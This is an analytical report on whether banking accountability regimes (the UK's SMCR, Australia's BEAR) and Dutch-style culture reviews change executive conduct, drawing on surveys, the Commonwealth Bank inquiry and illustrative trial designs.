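The same research complicates the case for clearer guidance, which firms often request. Pinsent Masons' *FCA to focus on SMCR conduct rules and cultural impact* reports a lawyer's view that managers wanted clarity to avoid being unnecessarily cautious, but the FCA declined to give specific guidance. Respondents to a 2023 call for evidence, summarised in HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime Consultation* (2025), said that unclear guidance could lead firms to over-comply. They have a point, since a manager who can't tell how much evidence is enough will keep collecting it. But with a detailed checklist, she would know exactly what her audience wants and could complete it without thinking much about the software. Regulators could instead state how much documentation they expect, but not what they will ask about the decision itself.

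Participants in psychology experiments usually risk little more than embarrassment, so the results may not carry over to executives who could lose their careers. A chapter on intelligence analysis published by the US National Academies calls accountability "no panacea" and argues for testing it in controlled field trials. No regulator appears to have run such a trial on bank executives, though the interviews in *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?* point to more diligent risk management in Australia.

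### What bankers say about caution

UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, published the first major survey of the SMCR's effects with the law firm Ashurst. The survey drew on responses from almost 60 senior managers and more than 25 institutions (UK Finance, 2019). Jones reported for Reuters that it found banks had become more cautious about taking risks, which UK Finance presented as part of a real improvement in culture. According to UK Finance's *SMCR*, however, some respondents thought the regime had made firms concentrate on recording decisions and actions instead of looking at culture as a whole.

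UK Finance lobbies for banks and used the report to ask for lighter rules for small ones, so it had a reason to emphasise costs. The managers also had a reason to say the regime had made them behave better. The report recommended that senior managers under investigation have a right to see their old files after leaving a bank, which shows that managers thought of records as evidence for their defence. The right seems fair, because otherwise the former employer holds most of that evidence.

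The Prudential Regulation Authority surveyed 140 firms in early 2020 and received 120 responses. Half reported that the regime had increased risk aversion in the industry, and smaller firms were slightly more likely to say so. Some firms attributed this partly to unclear expectations about documentation. 93% of firms said that people at the right level of seniority were making decisions, and the few others reported a tendency to pass decisions too far up. Passing decisions up to avoid blame therefore seems uncommon, at least by firms' own account to their regulator.

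In the most independent of these studies, *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context* (2025), the legal academics Hickman and Brener interviewed people who had helped to implement the regime or were personally subject to it. All of them seemed to agree that documentation and accountability had improved, but they disagreed about culture. Some said the regime had made decisions more conscientious. Others described managers who "lawyer up" or avoid risk, and a "cover your back" attitude that limits innovation (Hickman and Brener, *Accountability in UK Financial Services*). Interviews like these are good evidence that defensive behaviour exists, but they can't establish how common it is.

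All three studies measured opinions, and none counted the projects that executives refused or checked whether those projects were sound. The PRA's question about risk aversion also concerned the industry in general, so a firm could answer it from hearsay.

Even if banks did become more cautious, other rules may have caused much of the change. UK Finance noted that firms held ten times as much of the highest-quality capital as before the financial crisis. A House of Lords committee blamed the regulators' own culture of risk aversion for imposing costs on firms, according to Insurance Journal's *Regulators Are Harming UK as a Financial Center, Lords Warn* (2025).

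### Whether people still take the jobs

When the SMCR began in March 2016, lawyers and advisers described bankers who were trying to avoid it. Business Recorder's *Bankers jostle to be junior as UK accountability rules kick in* quoted an employment lawyer who said staff at client firms worried about becoming scapegoats. A former regulator said some firms hoped to "juniorise" positions, making them look less senior. But a person familiar with the launch said regulators were resisting this and attempts to blur accountability were not widespread.

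Two years later, the consultant Ben Blackett-Ord warned of a possible "brain drain" from the top of financial firms, but his evidence was mixed. *Held to account* (Blackett-Ord, 2018) reports a survey across Britain, the United States, Hong Kong and Singapore in which half the participants thought the level of scrutiny was about right, just over a quarter thought it too high, and a tenth thought it too low.

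There is little sign that a general shortage of candidates followed. The 2019 UK Finance survey found that banks could still attract staff, and 83% of the firms in the PRA's survey said the regime had not made any senior post hard to fill. A few firms had trouble finding heads of operations because the job carries broad responsibilities, and some made a similar point about chief risk officers. A few also thought fewer people were willing to be non-executive directors. Hickman and Brener were surprised to hear that the regime had little effect on recruitment and retention overall. Their interviewees did not support reports that candidates were demanding "danger money".

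By 2023 the industry's main complaint about filling posts was the wait for approval. UK Finance (2023) called the delays a huge challenge but described its members' experience of the regime as broadly positive.

These surveys mostly reached people who had accepted the jobs and firms that had filled them. The PRA had no figures to show whether the regime had deterred candidates from outside British finance. Some interviewees worried that firms would try to avoid risk by replacing a senior manager with someone from a similar background. The PRA also found that firms were nervous about hiring anyone with an adverse comment in a reference, even though people can learn from their mistakes. In both cases, a firm may hire the candidate who is easiest to justify instead of the one who would do the job best.

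### Useful records and useless ones

Law firms advertise record-keeping as self-protection. For example, Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner (2021) offered senior managers five steps to "best protect yourself", and said it often advised them on how to show they were meeting their duties. This is not a problem if the evidence that protects a manager also helps the bank.

A record is most useful if someone reads it while the decision can still change. Before the launch of the fraud software, a one-page note might say that two of the nine tests failed, that the head of payments wants to wait, and that the bank will switch off the software if it blocks more than one in 500 genuine payments. The committee can act on that, and so can the engineer on duty after the launch. Handover notes are also useful because the new manager can act on them when running the area. Some firms told the PRA that the regime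 had improved their handovers.

Minutes recording that the committee "noted the risks" are of little use, as is a 300-page pack with the failed tests on page 212. An email copied to six colleagues may be even less useful if it was sent so that the sender could later say they all knew.

Caution can also be either useful or merely defensive. Trying the software on 1% of payments first would reduce the harm from a failure, while sending the decision to a committee that knows less about software would only spread the blame. An outsider may find it hard to tell whether an executive hired consultants for their advice or to protect herself, but a supervisor can ask what she would have done if they had disagreed with her.

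The 2026 reforms cut what firms must file with regulators, but they won't greatly reduce the notes executives keep for themselves, because executives still have a duty to take reasonable steps.

### Is the extra caution a problem?

The PRA answered worries about recruitment by pointing out that the law only requires reasonable steps. In its 2019 *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report*, the FCA similarly told managers to do what they reasonably could and to think more broadly than controls and processes. This should reassure executives who are confident that the regulator will agree with them about what was reasonable, but it is less reassuring to those who expect to wait three years and spend a lot of money on lawyers before they know.

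Defenders of the regime can also say that it was partly meant to make British banks more cautious, because they took far too much risk before 2008. That is a strong reply to a banker who complains that he can no longer double his commercial property lending, but it doesn't justify refusing the fraud software. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards counted it as a failure that businesses could not get the loans they needed at an acceptable price (quoted in a Lords debate, Parallel Parliament, 2019). By that standard, a bank is also failing if it turns away sound borrowers to protect its executives.

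Hickman (2023) raises the concern that the regime won't deter people inclined to take excessive risks for large rewards, because the FCA is unlikely to pursue them. If so, the regime could make conscientious managers more hesitant while doing little to restrain reckless ones.

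## Evidence on whether the regimes changed conduct

Most research on the accountability regimes consists of asking people whether behaviour improved, and most respondents have said it did. How much weight their answers deserve depends on who asked them and what they stood to gain.

### What executives told the regulators

In its 2020 evaluation of Britain's SMCR, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) reported that 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms thought the regime had changed behaviour in the industry for the better. The PRA surveyed 120 banks and insurers, sending each one questionnaire for the senior manager who oversaw the regime there and another for the team that implemented it. It counted the team's answers as the firm's.

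The survey respondents were assessing a project they had run themselves, and they were reporting to a body that approves senior managers and can fine them. The PRA accepts that this makes the survey hard to interpret and advises "a degree of caution".

Only 83% of the senior managers in the survey said the regime had improved how they and their immediate colleagues worked, so about one in ten apparently thought it had improved the industry but not their own part of it. Some who saw no improvement said their firms had always taken individual accountability seriously, which may be true. But executives know much more about their own offices than about the rest of the industry, so 83% is probably a better estimate than the headline figures.

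Many of the improvements firms described, such as clearer lines of authority and more attention to who was responsible, were also only loosely related to misconduct. While 94% said handovers between managers had improved and 79% said board responsibilities were clearer, only 47% reported better whistleblowing procedures.

Reid argues in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that leaders are never likely to admit to being less than fully committed to the regime. Reid also objects that the sample covered less than a tenth of the roughly 1,500 firms the PRA regulates. That objection is weak, because a random sample of 120 firms would put the 94% within about four percentage points of the true figure.

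Polls by private companies found less enthusiasm. When the consultancy Duff & Phelps polled nearly 200 senior executives at the regime's first anniversary, 55% called its effect positive and 15% negative, according to FF News' *Increased Personal Liability has been good for the UK Financial Services*. Compliance Monitor's *Investment bankers show support for Senior Managers Regime* reports that 71% of nearly 200 professionals in a LexisNexis Risk Solutions poll thought the effect was positive. The polls had different questions and respondents, so the gap is only a rough sign of how much more positively people answer when a regulator is asking.

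The FCA's 2019 stocktake is less favourable to the regime, and partly for that reason it is more believable. The FCA interviewed 45 people at 15 banks, building societies and investment firms, and spoke to trade associations and staff at both regulators. It did not check the interviews against the firms' documents. Firms said the regime was affecting how senior managers thought, but most had started trying to change their culture before the regime began. Their reasons included past misconduct, the pay rules and ring-fencing, which made large banks separate their retail business from their investment banking.

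The FCA concluded that the regime was mainly helping firms to improve their controls, and firms expected this to improve behaviour later. It could not tell how far the regime was linked to culture. Many firms struggled to explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business, and most couldn't show that their assessments of certified staff worked. A regulator has little reason to exaggerate unfavourable findings about its own regime. These findings suggest that most of the change by 2019 was at senior levels.

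### What bank staff thought of their leaders

The PRA pointed to a staff survey as independent support for its results. The Banking Standards Board, a voluntary membership body for banks, ran the survey every year from 2016 to 2022. The Board later became the Financial Services Culture Board and closed in 2023. One of the survey's 36 regular statements was that senior leaders "take responsibility, especially if things go wrong". The share of staff who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019.

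This is better evidence than the PRA's survey because most respondents were judging their bosses rather than themselves. The samples were also large, with 28,113 responses from 22 firms in 2016 and 72,024 from 26 firms in 2018, according to the Banking Standards Board's *Banking Standards Annual Review 2018/2019*. Between 34% and 38% of staff who received the survey answered it. If contented staff were more likely to reply, the scores would be too high, but the trend would be wrong only if that tendency changed over time.

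| Share of staff who agreed | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior leaders take responsibility, especially if things go wrong | 58% | 66% | 68% |
| Senior leaders mean what they say | 62% | 70% | 73% |
| I feel comfortable challenging my manager's decisions | 74% | 78% | 81% |
| My firm encourages innovation in customers' best interests | 74% | 79% | 78% |

The main difficulty is that the regime and the survey both began in 2016, so there is no score from before the regime. Most of the eight-point rise came in the first year, and the score had already reached 66% in the 2018 survey, according to Out-Law. The Board said the rise "no doubt reflects" regulators' attention to responsibility and leadership. That seems too confident, because in those years banks were also preparing for ring-fencing, adjusting to new pay rules and running their own culture programmes, while the LIBOR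 and PPI scandals were receding.

The Board had no figures from other industries either, so it couldn't rule out that employees' views of their leaders were improving everywhere. A change in membership is a less likely explanation, because the Board's statistical analysis allowed for differences between firms and still found that views of leaders improved in 2017.

In the Banking Standards Board's survey, agreement that leaders mean what they say also rose by eight points between 2016 and 2019. No accountability rule requires bankers to be sincere, so staff may have come to think better of their leaders in general. Still, no other question in the survey moved as much, which is roughly what one would expect if a regime aimed at senior people were working.

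Answers to the questions more directly about misconduct hardly changed between 2016 and 2019. In 2019, 13% of staff said they had seen unethical behaviour rewarded, 14% found it hard to advance without "flexing their ethical standards", and 28% said they would worry about the consequences of raising a concern.

The later scores reflect the pandemic more than the regime. The share of employees who agreed that leaders take responsibility jumped to 72% in 2020 and fell back to 68% in 2021, according to IBE's *2021 FSCB Employee Survey*. The Financial Services Culture Board noted that leadership scores rose as firms responded to the lockdowns.

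The survey does seem to measure something that matters to customers. The Financial Services Culture Board found that firms whose staff gave higher scores for leadership and speaking up tended to receive fewer complaints, though it compared only a small number of firms. Before the Board closed, early results from joint work with the Bank of England, which had better data, suggested the same pattern. But well-run banks could have had good scores and few complaints without the regime. Scores on customer focus, which one would hope to see rise if banks were treating customers better, were largely flat after 2017.

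### The Australian study

The most detailed academic study of how one of these regimes affects executives is *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?* (2023), by Elizabeth Sheedy and Dominic Canestrari-Soh of Macquarie University. It covers BEAR, using a survey and 41 confidential interviews at 15 organisations. Eighteen of the participants were accountable persons, according to Sheedy's slides in Macquarie's *Risk Governance*.

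Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh set out a chain of causes:

1. BEAR makes it clear which executive is accountable for what.
2. Executives feel more accountable. They expect people whose opinion matters to them to judge their decisions, and to reward or punish them accordingly.
3. They therefore manage risk more diligently. They look for more information, anticipate objections and rely less on quick intuition.
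4. Junior staff copy them, and behaviour that people repeat often enough becomes the firm's risk culture.

The interviews support the first step well. One participant described workshops lasting several hours in which accountable persons worked through five or six case studies to find where their responsibilities overlapped. According to Banking Day's *Embracing the BEAR*, most participants thought writing the accountability statements and maps was worthwhile in itself because it exposed grey areas. Technology and data management were consistently hard to assign to one person, presumably because every part of a bank uses them.

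The second step is plausible but harder to establish. Sheedy reported in Risk Coalition's *Accountability and risk governance* (2020) that people registered as accountable persons felt the most accountable. But they were also directors and the most senior executives, who probably felt more accountable than their subordinates before BEAR existed. The researchers had not surveyed the same people before July 2018, so they could not separate the effect of registration from the effect of seniority.

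The evidence for the third step is mostly participants' accounts of themselves and their colleagues. Accountable persons reported spending more time checking what they were responsible for and delegating in a more structured way. Participants also described less groupthink in committees and more consultation with the risk and compliance teams. According to Sheedy's slides, the interviewees were executives in risk, compliance and assurance. They were well placed to notice whether colleagues consulted them more often, but they also had good reason to count it as an improvement.

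The best evidence of changed behaviour is banks' spending on controls. After Westpac's money-laundering scandal broke in late 2019, other banks reviewed their controls and invested more in them. *Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line* (Canestrari-Soh, 2021) argues that BEAR amplified this response because personally accountable executives feared the same shame and financial loss. Banks could now make investments in risk governance that they might not have approved before. This may well be right, but the accusations against Westpac gave other banks good reason to check their systems even without BEAR.

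The last step has the least evidence behind it. Sixty-five per cent of respondents reported an improvement in organisational culture, which is about 27 people if all 41 answered the question. Accountable persons and the people who report to them can say whether executives behave differently, but they are much less able to say whether a branch teller has started copying those executives.

Participants reported that the main drawback was the paperwork needed to document reasonable steps. The researchers had expected BEAR to increase stress at work, but such increases were uncommon. Stress was associated with a poor risk culture rather than with feeling accountable. In a poor risk culture, executives saw a gap between what the bank claimed to value and what it did. The study also found little evidence that banks had trouble recruiting executives or that managers had narrowed their attention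 to their own areas.

Banks that adopted BEAR enthusiastically and extended accountability further down the organisation reported bigger improvements in how they managed risk than other banks did. BEAR may work when a bank takes it seriously, or well-managed banks may have been both more enthusiastic about BEAR and more likely to improve without it. Some banks had done too little to train executives in delegating, which matters because, as one participant put it, "We can't delegate accountability but we certainly delegate the responsibilities".

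The lack of a baseline affects all of these findings. Suppose a risk executive rates her bank's culture at seven out of ten in 2020 and remembers it as a five in 2017. Between those years, a royal commission spent a year publicly exposing the industry's misconduct. The culture may have improved, but the hearings, rather than the accountability regime, could have caused that. The hearings could also have made her remember 2017 as worse than it seemed at the time.

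Even so, the study makes a reasonable case that BEAR led executives to pay more attention to risk, because many of the reports are specific and consistent with one another. It is much weaker evidence of a better culture, and interviews with executives can't show whether banks mistreated fewer customers. Canestrari-Soh also warned that the effect might fade as people forget the scandals.

### What experiments add

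Laboratory experiments avoid the baseline problem because the researchers decide who faces which rules. *Why bankers so often fail to comply with policies and regulations*, in The Conversation, describes an experiment in which Sheedy and her colleagues had 306 finance professionals make simulated decisions, such as granting loans and buying securities. Following the risk policy could mean giving up a profitable deal. Sheedy told Yun (2017), in *Profit-based incentives hurt compliance*, that when pay depended on profit, participants complied much less with the policy and the culture became less favourable to risk management. The results later appeared in a journal as *Incentives and culture in risk compliance* (2019).

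According to Radical Compliance's *Study* (2022), another experiment by Sheedy's team found that deferring pay made students and finance professionals behave more ethically in a tournament with several tiers of rewards.

Both experiments measured what people did, a large advantage over asking them whether they had improved. However, they varied pay, so they support the bonus rules that accompany the regimes more than the naming of executives. They also suggest that pay can limit the effect of naming. If profit-based pay can make professionals ignore a policy within a single session, a bank that names its head of lending but pays her mainly for loan volume weakens the effect of naming her.

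The experiments behind the third step of the BEAR chain did vary accountability. Sheedy's slides cite several, including two on auditors' judgment. But these experiments' findings, like those of the experiments Lerner and Tetlock reviewed, may not apply to executives whose careers are at stake.

### Whether executives expect to be judged

The chain also depends on executives believing that someone will judge them. Hickman doubted in 2022 that British regulators had done enough to convince them. Her article examined the SMCR's design, how regulators applied it and whether law can regulate culture at all. She concluded that the regime could greatly improve banking culture but that "inconsistent messaging and irresolute application" were holding it back. In *Reforming Bank Culture* (2023), she judged the regime fit for purpose in principle but falling short in practice.

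Hickman's assessment is legal, so it can show that the regime is badly applied but not how bankers responded. Hickman and Brener's later interviews suggested that the lack of enforcement mattered little except as a signal. This is compatible with her earlier view if executives respond to that signal, but it makes a few well-chosen cases look more useful than many.

More enforcement could also backfire. *The senior managers and certification regime in financial firms* warns that firms may develop a counterproductive culture if they see enforcement as rigid. Neither of these legal analyses can establish how much enforcement would be best. That would require comparing conduct under stricter and more lenient regulators.

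### Nobody seems to have measured misconduct

No published study appears to show whether any of these regimes reduced customer complaints, fines, losses or excessive risk-taking, or how they affected executive turnover. The British government credits the SMCR with a "key role" in improving standards, but HM Treasury said in its 2025 consultation that this view reflected feedback from an earlier call for evidence, so it too rests on opinion. The PRA's data on bonus cuts came closest to measuring an objective outcome, and they did not confirm any added effect.

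The regimes' staggered start dates look like a natural experiment. Britain's banks joined the SMCR in March 2016, and mortgage lenders that are not banks joined in December 2019. Suppose, using invented figures, that between 2015 and 2018 upheld mortgage complaints per 1,000 customers fell from 6.0 to 4.5 at banks and from 5.0 to 4.2 at the other lenders. The estimated effect of the regime would be the difference between the two falls, 1.5 minus 0.8, or a reduction of 0.7 complaints per 1,000 customers. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a fall in interest rates.

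No one appears to have published such a study of the accountability regimes. There are some good reasons why it would be difficult:

- Ring-fencing and tougher capital rules affected banks but not the other lenders, so the 0.7 would include their effects too.
- The other lenders knew from October 2015 that the government wanted to extend the regime to them, and may have started to prepare.
- Insurers joined the full SMCR in December 2018, but a similar regime had already covered their senior people in the interim, so they are a poor comparison group.
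- In Australia, BEAR reached the four largest banks only a year before the others, and the royal commission was investigating the industry during that year.

Complaints are at least numerous, but serious failures are so rare that even a large effect would be hard to detect. If a regime cut serious failures at big banks from an average of four a year to three, researchers would need about 28 years of data from before the change and another 28 from after it for the difference to be twice its standard error. Fines are an even worse measure, because they depend on how many cases a regulator chooses to bring.

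Economists have measured the effects of related rules on pay. Magee, Ng and Wright (2021), in *How executive remuneration responds to guidance*, found that Australian banks changed executive pay to fit APRA's guidance on prudent risk-taking from the first year it applied. *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules* uses pay data from six major British banks between 2014 and 2019, a period that includes the start of the SMCR, but it examines the bonus cap and deferral, not the SMCR itself. Pay is easier to study than misconduct because banks must report pay in a standard form every year, whereas nobody keeps a complete record of misconduct, and much of it stays hidden for years.

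Regulators could still create better evidence. If Parliament lets them abolish annual certification, they could drop it at some randomly chosen firms a year before the rest, and compare complaints and disciplinary cases between the two groups. This would test only the part of the regime that covers staff below senior managers, but the reforms would cut that part back most.

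## Naming executives compared with reviewing culture

The evidence that culture reviews reduce misconduct comes mainly from the Dutch central bank's account of its own work and from one well-documented case, an inquiry into Commonwealth Bank of Australia. It is no better than the evidence for naming executives. Nobody can yet say which of the two changes conduct more, though supervisors can use them to catch different problems.

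### Nineteen banks, reviewed by the Dutch

*Moving from reflex to reflection* (2023) covers the Dutch central bank (DNB)'s reviews of 19 banks since 2015, nine of them from elsewhere in the euro area. Most of the banks had worked on how their boards made decisions, for example by sharing information earlier and recording the views of risk and compliance staff. Banks that DNB reviewed more than once had become more willing to discuss their own bad habits.

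At about half the banks, however, the board's decision-making was still a problem, and risk and compliance staff often joined the discussion too late to change anything. About half also overrated their own risk culture, and those banks tended to leave even less room for internal criticism. This is a reason for caution about surveys in which executives say that accountability regimes have improved their firms, because overrating one's own culture may be part of the problem.

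DNB was judging its own work, and it had no comparison group of banks it left alone. It also chose most of the banks because it was already worried about them, and a bank picked at its worst moment will probably look better a few years later whatever the supervisor does.

DNB found that when executives fell out with one another, the non-executives often replaced one or two of them and changed nothing else. The remaining executives felt more or less exonerated, and in most cases the problems came back. A regulator who bans one executive and does nothing else might well get the same result.

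### The inquiry into Commonwealth Bank

In August 2017 APRA announced an inquiry into Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest financial institution. The bank had mis-sold credit card insurance, used an outdated definition of a heart attack in its life insurance policies, and faced a lawsuit over its anti-money-laundering controls. APRA appointed a panel of three, supported by its own staff and the consultancy Oliver Wyman. In a little over six months they interviewed directors and staff, ran a staff survey, and read the minutes and papers of the board and the executive committee.

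Laker, Broadbent and Samuel (2018), in *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia*, concluded that financial success had "dulled the senses of the institution". They described the bank as complacent, insular and slow to react to problems, with executives who valued consensus so highly that they seldom challenged one another.

Within each business unit, people generally understood who answered to whom. Responsibility became blurred when a problem crossed from one unit to another:

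- **Collateral records.** In 2006 the bank introduced a system to record the property and other assets that secured its loans. Eight years later, auditors found that the system had never had an owner in the business. The dispute over who should own it went up to the chief executive, who gave it to two executives jointly.
- **Money laundering.** Internal auditors issued three reports with the worst rating, "Red". Several heads of business units had serious concerns of their own between 2014 and 2016. One executive told the inquiry that the risk team was accountable for compliance, although under the bank's own model the business units owned the risks they created.
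- **Credit card insurance.** One unit issued the policies and another sold them, and they disagreed about how to fix the online sales process. The executive committee had no mandate to decide and was reluctant to force an agreement. The bank eventually refunded more than A$10 million to 65,000 customers.

In September 2017 the management committee that reviewed bonuses considered another failure and recorded that the processes were too complex to hold any person or team accountable. It then decided to no longer accept complexity as an excuse.

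An accountability map is supposed to expose gaps like these, and the panel told the bank to build on BEAR, which was about to start. But a map alone might not have been enough, because the bank could have drawn a complete-looking map that put a risk executive in charge of money-laundering compliance. The panel discovered the confusion by asking executives who was accountable and getting different answers.

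### The repair programme and its results

Commonwealth Bank gave APRA an enforceable undertaking to carry out the panel's 35 recommendations, which the bank turned into 177 milestones. APRA also made the bank hold an extra A$1 billion of capital from May 2018. APRA halved that requirement in November 2020 and removed the rest in September 2022, after checking that the changes would last (APRA, 2022).

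An outside reviewer, the consultancy Promontory, decided whether the bank had met each milestone. Promontory's *Independent Review of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia’s Remedial Action Plan* (2021) shows that the firm read the bank's evidence, interviewed staff and sat in on meetings, and took about 14 weeks on average to approve a milestone. Under one change, an executive who only partly met expectations on risk lost at least 10% of that year's short-term bonus, and one who failed to meet them lost all of it.

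The milestones on behaviour were harder to judge. One required senior leaders to become better at accepting challenge. The bank showed that it had measured its risk culture against an earlier baseline, reported the results to a board committee, revised its plans and studied how leaders had behaved during the pandemic. This is much better than a new values statement, but it is mostly evidence that the bank made an effort, not that its leaders became better at accepting challenge.

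By September 2021 the bank had carried out every recommendation. Commonwealth Bank's *2021 Annual Review* (2021) reports a reputation score of 65.0, slightly below its peers' average of 65.7, and staff engagement of 78%, against 83% for companies at the 90th percentile worldwide. On customers' willingness to recommend it, the bank ranked first among business customers and second among consumers. But the inquiry had noted that the bank had industry-leading customer satisfaction scores in the years when it was mistreating some of its customers, so good scores in 2021 can't show that it had stopped.

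In January 2026, Promontory's *RAP Sustainability Review* (2026) found that the improvements had lasted. Commonwealth Bank's *CBA Remedial Action Plan sustainability review* (2026) notes that the bank commissioned this review voluntarily. Promontory relied on information from the bank and was in effect checking its own earlier approvals. It said the real test would be outcomes, especially for customers, but its published summary gives no figures for those outcomes.

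Even good figures would not show that the inquiry caused the improvement. The money-laundering lawsuit and the loss of the executives' bonuses came just before APRA announced the inquiry, and the royal commission began while the inquiry was under way. A new chief executive took over in April 2018. BEAR applied to the bank from July, two months after the panel's report. The bank then changed its pay scheme and sold its life insurance businesses, and the pandemic also affected it during this later period.

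Other Australian banks are a poor comparison because, after the inquiry, APRA asked 36 of the largest banks, insurers and pension trustees to assess their own risk governance. APRA made National Australia Bank hold an extra A$500 million of capital based on its self-assessment.

### The two tools point by point

| | Naming executives | Reviewing culture |
|---|---|---|
| What supervisors can detect | Areas with no owner, and what an owner knew and did | Habits of a group, such as silence in meetings or late involvement of risk staff |
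| How soon | Gaps in the map at once, individual failures usually after harm | Before harm, if the supervisor picks the right bank in time |
| Whom supervisors can compel | The named executive and the firm | The firm, through other legal powers |
| Cost | Moderate for every firm, every year | High for each firm reviewed, and scarce experts |
| How firms game it | Vague statements, defensive records, a convenient owner | Coached interviews, meetings staged for the observer |
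| What failure looks like | A complete file on a bad decision | A frank report, an awayday and the same habits a year later |

The number of experts needed limits how widely supervisors can use culture reviews. FINSIA, a professional body for the Australian finance industry, reported that a Dutch team of 13 had carried out about 100 assessments in eight years, or roughly one per expert per year. At that pace, the PRA would need about 500 experts to review each of its 1,500 or so firms every three years. An accountability regime can cover all of those firms from the day it starts, but it costs firms across the British financial sector roughly £430 million a year.

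Culture reviewers can in principle act before a breach occurs, and DNB's *Supervision of governance, behaviour and culture* emphasises detecting risky behaviour early. In practice, supervisors often choose a bank because something has already gone wrong. APRA's inquiry, for example, came after years of incidents at Commonwealth Bank. Executives' duty to take reasonable steps applies every day, even at banks that nobody is worried about, so it may prevent some problems earlier than a review would, although enforcement comes much later.

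A review also has little force by itself. One participant quoted by Starling Insights argued that supervisors must be prepared to demand changes in senior posts and need a legal basis to do so. At Commonwealth Bank, APRA relied on the undertaking and the extra capital. If a bank has to hold A$1 billion more capital and its shareholders expect a 10% return, the requirement might cost it up to A$100 million a year. That is far more than Carlos Abarca's fine over the TSB migration, and it gives the board a good reason to finish fixing the problems.

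Neither tool is easy to protect from gaming. A chair who knows a reviewer is coming can invite objections at that meeting and ignore them for the rest of the year. The reviewer can check by reading older minutes and asking junior staff what usually happens, but that takes more of the experts' time.

### Four countries that cannot settle the question

| Country | Named executives | Culture reviews |
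|---|---|---|
| Britain | Main tool, since 2016 | Mostly staff surveys run by an industry body |
| Netherlands | Not the main tool | Main tool, with on-site reviews |
| Australia | Since 2018 | Commonwealth Bank inquiry, then self-assessments |
| Ireland | Since 2023–24 | On-site reviews of five banks in 2018 |

Comparing misconduct in Britain and the Netherlands would be very weak evidence of whether naming executives or reviewing culture works better, partly because culture reviews vary so much. Global Relay's *How bank supervisors can better address behavior and culture* separates on-site Dutch reviews from surveys and self-assessments, which supervisors can use without visiting a bank.

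The countries also adopted these tools in response to trouble. Participants told Starling Insights that supervisors had typically stepped up their work on culture after a crisis. Governments are then also likely to hold inquiries, fine banks and tighten pay rules, while banks replace executives. If misconduct falls, any of these could be the reason, or it might have fallen anyway because the scandal marked an unusually bad period.

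The Dutch reviewers have worked in other countries, including Ireland, so the countries aren't independent cases. The countries also count misconduct differently, so the one with the stricter regulator could look worse. In 2020, the Prudential Regulation Authority could not compare the SMCR with foreign regimes because Britain had started much earlier than most other countries.

### How each tool can help the other

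The best case for using both is that a review can reveal a problem nobody is responsible for, and a named executive can then be made responsible for fixing it. In the collateral example, an auditor or reviewer could find that the system had no owner, and the supervisor could insist that the bank name one person as its owner in the accountability map.

Under the accountability principles set out by the panel at Commonwealth Bank, the head of a business unit answers for a product from start to finish, even if another unit does some of the work. All the senior executives also share responsibility for raising problems that affect the whole bank. Without this shared duty, a list of owners could make the divisions between units worse, because an executive could look after her own area and ignore a failure in another.

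Reviews can also make individual accountability fairer. If reviewers find that the whole executive committee discouraged objections, a regulator has less reason to blame only the executive whose product failed.

### How they can get in each other's way

Suppose a reviewer asks an executive why she approved a risky product. She says that the chief executive wanted it, she didn't fully understand it and nobody else objected. The reviewer needs to hear this, but to an investigator it sounds like an admission that she failed to take reasonable steps.

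If she expects the reviewer to pass on her answer, she may say only that the committee followed its usual process. She is unlikely to volunteer that she was afraid of looking stupid, even though she has a duty to be open with regulators. This is an inference from her incentives, and it is unclear how often it happens. The risk seems greatest where one institution both reviews culture and penalises executives, as Ireland's central bank does.

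DNB examines groups rather than individuals, which probably helps people speak honestly. A regulator could go further and promise not to use what people say in a culture review as evidence against them, but still use emails and minutes it obtains in other ways. It might occasionally lose a case because of that promise, but regulators bring so few cases against senior managers that more honest interviews would probably justify that loss.

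Deadlines cause a different conflict, because DNB found that pressure from supervisors can strengthen a bank's habit of reaching for quick fixes. It also warned that detailed plans imposed from the top work for improving processes but not for changing behaviour, which requires room to experiment and make mistakes. A named executive who has to show progress by a deadline will prefer the detailed plan. Commonwealth Bank's 177 milestones look a lot like such a plan, and Promontory repeatedly warned about "change fatigue" among staff. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the bank revised its plans as it measured results. Still, supervisors should probably give an executive responsible for a cultural problem more time than one responsible for a faulty computer system.

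### A study that could separate the effects

Suppose a country without an accountability regime is about to introduce one for 120 medium-sized banks and insurers. Instead of starting everywhere at once, the regulator assigns the firms by lot to four groups of 30:

| Group | Years 1 to 3 | From year 4 | Fall in faulty files per 1,000 by the end of year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Neither tool | Both | 3 |
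| B | Named executives | Both | 7 |
| C | Culture review | Both | 9 |
| D | Both | Both | 16 |

The last column contains invented results for the main outcome, which the researchers would have to choose before the draw. In this example, the outcome is the number of customer files with a serious error, such as a policy sold to someone who can't claim on it. Assessors would check a random sample of files from each firm without knowing which group the firm was in. This is better than counting complaints or internal warnings, because those also depend on how willing people are to speak up.

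The falls in group A would have happened anyway, so they are subtracted from the falls in the other groups. On that basis, naming alone prevented 4 faulty files per 1,000, reviews alone prevented 6, and the two together prevented 13. That is 3 more than the sum of their separate effects, which suggests that they reinforce each other. A total below 10 would suggest that they weaken each other.

Chance could still explain some of this. Suppose the change at individual firms has a standard deviation of 10 files. Comparing all 60 firms that had named executives with the 60 that didn't gives an average effect of 5.5 files, which would be convincing because it is three times its standard error of about 1.8. But the standard error of the extra 3 files is about 3.7, so the apparent reinforcement could easily be due to chance. Reducing that standard error to 1.5 would require more than 700 firms,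 and reviewing half of them at the Dutch pace would take about 350 years of experts' time. A realistic trial could probably show whether each tool works, but not whether combining them strengthens or weakens their effects.

The researchers should also track how long firms take to fix a problem after the first internal warning, since delay was so damaging at Commonwealth Bank. Staff surveys would be a useful secondary measure, and researchers at Macquarie University already have an 18-question survey on risk culture. *Quantifying culture and its implications for bank riskiness* (2021), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, estimated that improving a bank's culture by one standard deviation would reduce its risk by 25%. That is a reason to measure culture, though it doesn't show that supervisors know how to improve it.

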